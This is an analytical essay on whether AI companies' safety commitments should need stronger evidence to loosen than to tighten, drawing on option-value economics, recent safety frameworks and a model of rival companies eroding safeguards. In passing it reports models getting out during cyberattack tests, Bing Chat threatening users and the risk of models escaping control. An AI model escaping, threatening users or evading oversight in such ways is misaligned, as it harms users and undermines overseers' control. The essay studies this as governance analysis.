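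### The same cut-off in both directions

Evidence for removing a safeguard and evidence for adding one both bear on whether *r* is above or below 0.001, and the answer does not depend on what the company did last year. This is a reason to doubt that a company needs 3,000 clean trials to remove a safeguard but only a suspicion to add one.

Suppose two companies have identical models and test results, but one has a filter and the other has never had one. If *r* is 0.002 on average, given the evidence, both should have the filter, and if it is 0.0005, neither should. Unequal stakes therefore support requiring stronger evidence of safety than of danger, but they don't support favoring the existing arrangement.

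Relying on the stakes alone creates a practical problem. If the possible loss is large enough that a company must run 3,000 trials before removing a filter, the company must also run 3,000 trials before declining to add one. There are many safeguards that no company has adopted, and nobody expects a company to disprove the need for each one. The usual solution is to require evidence only when there is a credible suspicion that a safeguard is needed, but then most of the dispute is about what counts as credible.

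Treating loosening more strictly just because it is loosening requires a fact that applies to removing a safeguard but not to never having had one. Several facts might qualify, but some of them support a different conclusion.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar problem about land. Someone can develop a wilderness now or leave it alone and decide later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness. According to a reading list from the Maxwell School at Syracuse University, Arrow and Fisher found that irreversible conversion "should be slower when there is uncertainty" about the future value of what it would destroy. Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year.

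Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing would end all control over who uses the model, and the company could not reverse it because people would keep copies. Publishing is worth $10 million in each of the next two years. But there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it in either year leads to a loss of $150 million.

If the company publishes now, it gains 20 and loses 15 on average, for a net gain of 5, so by the ordinary calculation it should publish. But suppose it will learn within a year whether the model is dangerous. If it waits, it gives up the first year's gain of 10 and publishes in the second year only if the model is safe. It then gains 9 on average instead of 5.

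| | The company learns the answer during the year | The company learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 5 | 5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 9 | 0 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better than both. Economists measure the advantage of waiting in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) works out how they are related. The quasi-option value, 9 here, is what learning is worth to someone who has decided to wait. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, 4 here, is the net gain from waiting. The company should publish now only if doing so were worth at least 4 more.

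This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before an irreversible loosening, but it has limits. The OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the argument needs uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Many loosenings are easy to reverse. If the company in the example could withdraw the model after a year, before any harm occurred, it would gain 19 by publishing now, and waiting would be a mistake. Removing a filter from a model that the company runs on its own servers is closer to this reversible case. Even then, being able to switch the filter back on is not enough, because someone could use the unfiltered model to do permanent damage before the company notices.

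The learning condition is less obvious. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. A company might learn this way by waiting for better tests or for a rival's experience. But relaxing a restriction may be the only way to find out whether users still need it. In that case the company learns nothing by waiting, and the right-hand column of the table applies. A trial with a small group of users would often be the best answer, since it produces information while putting few people at risk. However, the models got out in OpenAI's cyberattack tests, which were also an attempt to learn by lowering safeguards.

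Adding a safeguard can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD makes this point about policy costs and investment, and Traeger makes it about sunk investments. A company might build an expensive monitoring system that it turns out not to need, or it might pause and permanently lose its lead, as Anthropic feared in 2026. So the value of waiting can sometimes count against adding a safeguard. The risk of thousands of deaths clearly outweighs the risk of wasting some engineering time. It is much less clear that it outweighs the risk of losing a lead, because Anthropic believed that its lead also reduced the danger.

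A more basic problem is that irreversibility gives no special weight to safeguards that already exist. A company that launches a new product without a filter risks the same permanent harm as one that removes the filter from an old product. Irreversibility lowers the cut-off for having the filter in both cases. It makes the principle about danger and safety more demanding, and it supports adding safeguards early, since the company can usually remove them later.

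### Getting a safeguard back

The cost of building a safeguard does favour keeping one that already exists. In the first calculation, *C* included everything the company spends on the safeguard. Suppose half of that is the cost of building it, spread over all the uses it will ever cover. The company cannot recover that money by removing the safeguard and saves only the running cost, so the cut-off falls from 0.001 for adding the safeguard to 0.0005 for keeping it. If *r* is 0.0007, a company should not build the safeguard, but should keep it running if it already has it. Showing that *r* is below the lower cut-off would take about 6,000 clean trials.

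The time needed to restore a safeguard also matters. Without the filter, a service with 1,000 uses a day and a true *r* of 0.002 causes two serious harms a day. If the company can restore the filter within a day of noticing the mistake, the service will cause at most about two more. If the company has dismissed the reviewers, ended the contracts and let the software fall out of date, and needs 90 days to rebuild, the service will cause 180 more.

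Some evidence suggests that the major safeguards would be slow to restore. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has stressed how much effort it took to implement the ASL-3 protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection it was already using. It gave up promises about stronger ones it had not yet built, so the difficulty of restoring safeguards has little force as an argument against version 3.0.

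A company can answer the argument about time without new evidence about *r* by keeping the safeguard on standby, testing that it still works and naming the person who will turn it back on. This may be expensive, but it will keep a mistaken loosening short.

A promise is different, because the company can reinstate its wording in a day and still lack the safeguard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter on AI as thezvi, feared that Anthropic would invest too little in safeguards without the threat of having to stop, which had pushed it to prepare them. Williams and Freund are more hopeful about the published roadmap, because it sets out concrete goals that outsiders can check.

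### A proposer who profits

If a company makes a promise because it expects to be tempted to break it, its later request for release is weak evidence that release is a good idea, since the company would ask either way. The usual image for a binding promise is the sailor who has himself tied to the mast before he hears the Sirens, knowing that he will later beg his crew to untie him. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic board member used this image in February 2026 to describe what the company was giving up.

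The company is tempted to remove a safeguard because it saves the whole of *C*, while others bear most of *L*. If the company would bear a tenth of the loss, its own loss is only 100 times the cost, so its cut-off is 0.01 instead of 0.001. It could then sincerely propose removing a safeguard when *r* is 0.005, five times the public's cut-off for keeping it.

The company also chooses the evidence. Suppose each test has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the company runs 14 independent tests and publishes only the best result, a dangerous model has a 51% chance of being cleared at least once. This can happen without anyone lying, because people keep testing until they get a result they like.

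Anthropic has acknowledged a version of this problem. Williams and Freund report that the company argued its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because of the burdens that would follow. Companies may also describe their revisions selectively. Zhu found that they left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings, though he does not infer intent.

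The acknowledgement also supports an argument against the stricter standard. If a higher burden of proof gives an unwelcome result more serious consequences, it also gives people a stronger motive to avoid that result. Anthropic gave this as a reason for separating its risk assessments from automatic consequences. The argument has some force when the company runs and interprets the tests, but much less when somebody else does.

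For this reason, I-want-more-evidence is often the wrong response to a biased proposer. <br>

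## The case for one standard in both directions

If a loosening is suspect because the company profits from it, someone outside the company should judge the evidence, but it doesn't follow that loosening needs more evidence than tightening. On one view, a company should change a commitment whenever the better argument favours the change, whether that loosens or tightens it.

This view is compatible with the arithmetic of rare harms, which gives the same cut-off for removing a filter as for never having one. The view's supporters reject only the extra burden of proof that some people place on a change just because it loosens a commitment.

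### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has made the fullest case for judging revisions this way. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. In a personal post published with version 3.0, he asked readers to judge whether the changes were good, without strongly presuming that change is either bad or fine. He wanted it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard.

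Karnofsky's argument starts from how little anyone knew in 2023. Anthropic recalls that language models were then essentially chat interfaces, and the company was trying to choose safeguards for models several generations away. Karnofsky and METR had based their proposals on what would keep the risk low, not on what a company could achieve. He assumed that companies would object to anything impossible, and he did not expect the policies to become so difficult to revise.

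Some of the commitments worked. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy. People across the company had to keep the filters' running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide on exemptions and get partner platforms to use the filters too. Because of the policy, these people knew the work mattered. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the work deserved as much effort as it got.

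Karnofsky thinks the security commitments were less well aimed. They led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it required protection against technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded sophisticated insiders, in which case Anthropic probably met the standard even without the data limits. This confusion may be part of why Anthropic rewrote the footnote on insiders in May 2025.

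The higher levels were even harder to meet. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its most demanding security standard as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to get that kind of protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

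This meant that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, but the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to do the same. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky was defending a change he had led, which released his own employer from an obligation. But he admits to pressure on the risk assessments, which reflects badly on the company, and his examples are specific enough to be useful. They show that a badly chosen commitment can waste effort that would have reduced risk elsewhere. Someone who demands stronger evidence for loosening than for tightening could still accept all of this evidence, so it does not show that both deserve the same standard.

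In practice, Karnofsky favours a mild asymmetry. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report explaining why its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when staff have proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He likes this because it discourages changes that increase risk without forbidding them. Under a similar provision in the new roadmap, Anthropic will try not to lower its goals merely because it failed to meet them. Both make loosening harder than tightening, but they do so by requiring an explanation rather than a higher level of proof.

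### What companies do when promises are hard to withdraw

Karnofsky's account also suggests that a company that expects it could never withdraw a promise may promise less, word the promise vaguely, or distort test results so that the promise never takes effect. Any of these could leave the public worse off than a clear promise that the company might later withdraw. These predictions are about how companies behave, so it should be possible to check them.

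If companies promise less when commitments are harder to loosen, their documents should contain fewer commitments as loosening gets harder, and companies that saw the reaction to version 3.0 should write more modest frameworks. Karnofsky provides some direct support, writing that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy if he had known how people would treat revisions. Gallagher gives another example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Just before California's law on frontier AI took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. However, the law penalises a company for breaking its framework, so this example may reflect fear of a penalty rather than difficulty in revising.

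The history of Anthropic's first policy suggests otherwise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. If they believed this, it did not stop the company from promising a great deal, though they may not yet have known how demanding those promises would be.

One could test whether companies respond to stricter revision rules with vague wording by comparing a company's commitments before and after they became harder to revise, or by comparing companies with strict and lax revision procedures. No such comparison seems to have been published, so the available evidence comes from individual cases. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards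 against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

Vagueness was useful to OpenAI here, but the company could have revised its framework whenever it liked. Google DeepMind dropped its "2x" figure, and xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty, when little stood in the way of a revision. Companies therefore have reasons to write vaguely besides the difficulty of revising. Anthropic wrote unusually definite commitments even though its board had to approve every revision. It acknowledges that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would betray the spirit of the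 policy and gave up the levels instead.

If companies were distorting their test results, scores would gather just below the thresholds, tests would get easier as models approached them, and outsiders who repeated the tests would find more danger than the company had. Karnofsky reports the pressure but denies that it distorted results. The most suspicious case is xAI's. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI set its limit of 50% on a test of dishonesty, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. One score just under the limit is weak evidence, since xAI may have made the model more honest or may only have made it better at that test. In any case, xAI was free to change the limit, so its promise was never hard to withdraw.

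There is also evidence against bending. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 when it could have argued that the model did not need them. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical even though the rating obliged it to add stronger safeguards. But the burden was manageable for both companies. Anthropic calls its costs "reasonable", and OpenAI's pause in training was short. Karnofsky is worried about a result that would stop a company for years, and no company has yet had to announce such a result.

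Even if the pressure does distort results, a promise that is easier to withdraw may not be better. Suppose a strict promise leads a company to hide the danger in three out of ten dangerous models. The promise still protects the public from the other seven. If the company could easily withdraw it, the company might report all ten honestly, but adding safeguards would then be voluntary. The public would be better protected only if the company added them to more than seven models.

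Honest reports about the other three would also have some value if governments or rival companies acted on them. But Karnofsky expects very little such action while the evidence is ambiguous, which weakens his own case for replacing the promise with the report.

### Whether new restrictions should carry the burden

Some people would go further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new restriction. Needless safeguards also do harm, often to users who have done nothing wrong. The US nuclear regulator partly follows this approach, since it must usually show that a new requirement for an existing plant would make the plant substantially safer and be worth the cost.

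Bommasani, Arora and colleagues made the best-known statement of a similar view in AI in September 2024, during a dispute over a California bill, SB 1047. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, they wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. Otherwise, a law might do more harm than good. They recommended studying how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. They also wanted researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matched possible developments, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm, with suitable responses. People who disagree about what AI will do could then still agree on how to respond to each development. Such a blueprint could also list the findings that would justify removing a measure.

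Bommasani and colleagues were writing about legislation, which binds every company and is hard to repeal. A company can try a safeguard of its own and drop it a year later, so by their reasoning it should need less evidence to add one. This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to make company commitments very hard to loosen, because the harder a commitment is to withdraw, the more evidence a company should want before making it.

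Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased. Companies don't publish everything they know. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company never issued a public report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. By the calculation used earlier for clean trials, nine successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 28% with 95% confidence.

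Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They note that five of the 2024 article's seventeen signatories had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. The article later added a general notice that some affiliations were unlisted. People can also profit from preventing a tightening, although this does not refute the article's argument.

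Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use, while process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to assess risks, report incidents or let outsiders test their models. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one, but they treat it as a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce more evidence. They list fifteen process rules.

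The same distinction applies to loosening. OpenAI dropped its promise of continued access for outside researchers, and xAI dropped its requirement for outside testers. Both decisions made every later change harder to judge. Dropping such a commitment needs a stronger justification than adjusting a threshold, because outsiders can still test the effects of a new threshold. This is a reason to require more evidence for loosening than for tightening, but it covers only some commitments.

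Casper and colleagues consider the burden of process rules generally light, but there are exceptions. Anthropic's three-monthly tests displaced more thorough ones, and a longer interval might have produced better evidence. So decisions to loosen a process rule should depend on whether outsiders will know more or less afterwards, not on whether the company will do less work.

People also disagree about what counts as evidence. *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from highly general AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts modelling, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harms. Using one standard means accepting the same kinds of evidence for loosening a commitment as for tightening it. If a simulated attack can help justify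 a filter, a simulation in which the filter makes no difference should count as some evidence for removing it.

### What the filters cost

The case against needless safeguards depends on the burden they impose, which can change quickly. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their jailbreak filters increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, they reported that a redesigned system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the computing. Other safeguards, such as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, remain more expensive.

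Suppose a wrong refusal costs a user $5 and an ordinary answer takes two cents of computing. The older filters would cost about 2.4 cents per request and the newer ones about 0.27 cents, so the rate of harm needed to justify the filters would fall to about a ninth of its previous level. A company that had reasonably decided against them in 2025 might have had to add them in 2026, with no new evidence that its model was dangerous. Someone who judges each change on its merits would see this, but someone defending the existing arrangement might miss it.

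A low average rate of wrong refusals can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If one request in a thousand were about microbiology, and all the wrong refusals fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filters wrongly blocked half of them. A company that wants to relax a filter for biologists should publish the rate for biologists.

The filters now place very little burden on most users, though, so they are a poor example of a restriction that a company should have to justify before adopting. The argument is much stronger against a pause of several years, or a security programme that takes most of the safety staff away from other work. The size of the burden matters in these cases, and it would matter just as much if the company were deciding whether to keep the measure.

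### What version 3.0 gained and lost

Williams and Freund initially reacted badly to Anthropic's revision but became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options for the company. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause in the old policy, which would give it a reason to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return.

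In return, Anthropic offered regular Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund thought these measures, with the roadmap, made up for some of the loss, but they still expected the revision to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They doubted that a report admitting to high risk would warn the world as credibly as a pause would have. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. The loss of the pause troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to go through with one.

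They observe that evidence about rivals used to be a condition for loosening Anthropic's safeguards and is now a condition for tightening them, which matters a great deal for the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had nothing similar. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

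The starting point would make little difference if the evidence were clear, but it may determine the decision in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", where its tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous. A single standard for both directions does not settle what to do when the arguments are evenly balanced, so somebody has to choose a default. For the more demanding safeguards, Anthropic has chosen one that lets it continue.

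### Who decides which argument is better

The critics of version 3.0 partly agree with Karnofsky. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause when a pause would make no sense, just because it once promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks Anthropic should never have published such a policy and should answer for breaking its word.

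Their complaint is largely about people who relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher quoted by thezvi, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes that the old one played some part in recruitment. He also thinks employees, himself included, showed poor judgement in making the commitments sound ironclad, but he questions whether the commitments made regulation worse.

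Habryka gives an example in his comments on Karnofsky's post. He used to warn people who wanted America to stay ahead of China that China would steal the model weights. They would reply that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if Anthropic had made no such promise.

This kind of reliance makes withdrawing a promise different from never having made one, a distinction the argument from high stakes could not support. But it mainly supports giving people early notice, since more evidence about how dangerous the model is would not help someone who had already chosen a career because of the promise. According to Thomas, discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to Anthropic's staff by January 2025, about thirteen months before the public heard of it.

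Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be a "living document". A LessWrong commenter, aysja, replied that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. Mowshowitz agrees. But even if the right to revise extended that far, it would not explain why Anthropic should judge its own reasons, because a policy can be easy to change and still let someone else decide whether the case for a change is good enough.

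Under version 3.0, Anthropic set its own goals, assessed its own progress and decided what to remove from its published reports. It had to get an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company had significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework".

Karnofsky gives practical reasons for this. Reviewers would see very sensitive information, and if they criticised Anthropic unfairly, it could not easily respond publicly without revealing more. Many suitable people have friends at the company, and many suitable charities may hope for donations from its employees. He concedes that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower, and says the company was already trying to arrange reviews before it had to.

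These difficulties are real, but they come from a shortage of reviewers, not from the need to revise. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create the organisations it lacks by committing to work with them. It could also require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. Neither step would stop it from correcting a bad threshold.

Gallagher proposes accounting as a model. In the United States, an expert body overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards for public companies. It changes them fairly often, but a company that finds one inconvenient has to persuade someone else to change it.

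## The case for tying safeguards to what rivals do

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that several companies build models of similar ability, so the danger to the public depends on all of them. A safeguard at one company may achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. If that is right, a company could have good grounds to loosen a commitment without learning anything new about its own model.

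### The collective-action argument

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the risk from all developers together. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

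This argument combines the modest claim that a safeguard does less good when rivals lack it with the bolder claim that a company makes the world more dangerous if it stops while its rivals continue.

The modest claim fits the arithmetic of rare harms, in which a safeguard is worth having when *r*, the chance of harm per use without it, exceeds *C*/*L*, its cost divided by the loss. Suppose a filter blocks everyone who wants help with a weapon, but a share *s* of them go to a rival and succeed there. The filter then prevents only 1 − *s* of the harm, so it is worth having when

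*r* > *C* / (*L* × (1 − *s*))

If *C*/*L* is 0.001, the cut-off is 0.001 when nobody switches and 0.01 when nine in ten do. A company that estimates *r* at 0.005 should keep the filter in the first case and could reasonably drop it in the second.

What rivals do is relevant evidence because it affects how much harm a safeguard prevents. But if the rival adds a good filter and only one person in ten can still switch successfully, the formula's cut-off falls to about 0.0011, and the company should put its own filter back. Anyone who uses this argument to loosen a safeguard has to accept it when it supports tightening one.

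### What the companies have written

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took rivals' models into account. Some of the wording was loose. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this would mean that neither of two equally dangerous models reached the threshold, since an attacker who lost one could use the other. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test.

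OpenAI has the most explicit marginal-risk clause, meaning a provision that lets a company judge its model by the risk it adds to what rivals have already released. The company announced it in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
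- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI also promises in the framework to share information that supports its claim to be more protective. Fortune (2025) contrasted the clause with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release any model above "medium risk".

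The conditions are demanding, but OpenAI can take rivals into account without meeting them. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. A rival's careless release could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, and OpenAI might never call this an adjustment. Outsiders would have to find it in the reasoning that OpenAI publishes with major releases.

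Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes comparison with rivals part of the company's ordinary review. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It can also accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI must stay ahead of its rival. Google DeepMind does not have to announce that a comparison affected its decision. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

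DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards against misalignment, or deployment safeguards for models that speed up AI research. This limit is sensible because a rival's misaligned model does not make DeepMind's own less dangerous.

Anthropic's position has changed twice. In 2023, it envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this escape clause, in a footnote, made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

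In Version 3, Anthropic unconditionally promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, or better ones, whatever its rivals do. An appendix adds duties that depend on competitors. The heaviest applies when Anthropic is in the lead with a "highly capable" model, and requires it to delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

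Triggering the duty to delay takes much stronger evidence than ending it. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but it may stop once it no longer *believes* that the lead is significant. Because competitors keep much of their work secret, Anthropic will find it hard to get clear evidence of a lead and easy to doubt that its lead is significant.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
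|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Rigorous confirmation of the rival's weaker safeguards, and an assessment that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | An assessment of the remaining risk, which may take other public models into account | Clear evidence that it leads, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors are safe, before it must delay |
| Who judges | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, joined by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if rivals play a major role in a decision to proceed |
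| What the public learns | That OpenAI has made an adjustment, with evidence that it is still more protective | Nothing specific to the comparison | How Anthropic compared itself with rivals, possibly with redactions |
| Direction | Mainly loosening, though OpenAI may have to tighten again if the rival improves | Mainly loosening | Tightening above a fixed minimum, though a comparison can also justify going ahead |

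The disclosures in Anthropic's column apply when the company believes industry-wide risk is high and bases its decision to go ahead partly on what other developers are doing. Anthropic must then explain what it knows about their models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This gives readers much more to check than DeepMind's provision does, although nobody outside Anthropic has to agree before it proceeds.

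Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions only if every competitor with highly capable models can show that the risk is contained, so a single competitor that can't show this releases Anthropic from the promise. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time. If two companies both adopted this promise, each could wait for the other to meet the standard first without breaking its word. Anthropic also promises to copy a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar. This second promise avoids the deadlock because a single rival can trigger it, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model while catching up.

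### Two companies, each slightly safer than the other

Critics of these clauses fear that companies will cite one another's weakened safeguards to justify weakening their own. Whether this happens depends on details that are easy to miss.

Suppose companies A and B each allow their own model to add slightly less risk, say 10% less, than the other's already does. Risk here is the number of serious incidents a model causes in a year. A is careful, and its model starts at 2 incidents a year, while B is careless, and its model starts at 10.

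A may loosen its safeguards until it reaches 9. B's limit is then 90% of 9, or 8.1, and since B is already at 10, it cannot use the rule to loosen further. The safeguards hold from then on, with A having lost most of its advantage but still just short of B's original level.

Now suppose each company overestimates the other's risk by 20%, perhaps because it cannot see all of the other's safeguards. A thinks B's risk is 12, so it allows itself 10.8. B then thinks A's risk is about 13, so it allows itself 11.7, and the risk they allow keeps rising as they repeat this.

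| | A, if both measure correctly | B, if both measure correctly | A, if both overestimate by 20% | B, if both overestimate by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| A moves | 9 | 10 | 10.8 | 10 |
| B moves | 9 | 10 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| A moves | 9 | 10 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| B moves | 9 | 10 | 12.6 | 13.6 |

Each company sincerely believes it is the safer one, yet after nine moves the higher of the two figures has doubled to 20. If *m* is the margin by which a company must be safer and *e* is its overestimate, the slide continues whenever

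(1 − *m*) × (1 + *e*) > 1

An overestimate of just over 11% is enough to cancel a 10% margin. A 17% margin would withstand an overestimate of 20%, but if the companies overestimated each other's risk by a factor of two, each would have to stay at least 50% safer. No company can measure a rival's risk to within 11%. In August 2026, OpenAI needed more than three weeks to decide whether its own model, Astra, was Critical. "More protective" is therefore a weak condition unless the company says by how much.

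Even when everyone measures risk correctly, safeguards can also weaken if each company may make any change that raises total risk only slightly. If each change raises it by 5%, total risk doubles after about 14 changes. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. A company can prevent it by measuring every change against the risk on a fixed date instead of today's risk.

A new company could arrive with a risk of 30. A and B could then both rise to 27, so the least responsible developer would set the standard for everyone. A minimum that doesn't depend on rivals, like Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, limits how far risk can rise. If the newcomer later improves or goes out of business, a rule that only permits loosening lets A and B stay at 27. But if the rule requires each company to be safer than the other, B must come down to 24.3, then A to 21.9, so the same rule reduces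 risk.

### When a rival's release makes a safeguard pointless

Even in the case where the slide stopped, A's loosening raised the total from 12 incidents a year to 19, assuming the two companies' incidents can be added together. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out this loosening, even though A remained safer than B. But if every attacker already used B's model, A could drop its filter without causing any more attacks. How strong the case for loosening is depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

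For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say the case for tying safeguards to what rivals do holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models may have different strengths. They also doubt the first two, because an attacker may never have heard of an obscure model with no safeguards, or may lack the computing power or skill to run it. A filter on a famous chatbot would still stop that person.

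The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a rival's chatbot encourages delusions, a company that removes its own safeguards exposes more people to a harmful model. Loss of control is similar. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

A company would also need to know what the rival's model can do and how well it is protected. Developers may exaggerate their models' abilities, and they may keep safeguards secret for security reasons. Williams and colleagues expect bias to make matters worse, since a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate those of its competitors, the kind of error that keeps the two companies in the example lowering their safeguards.

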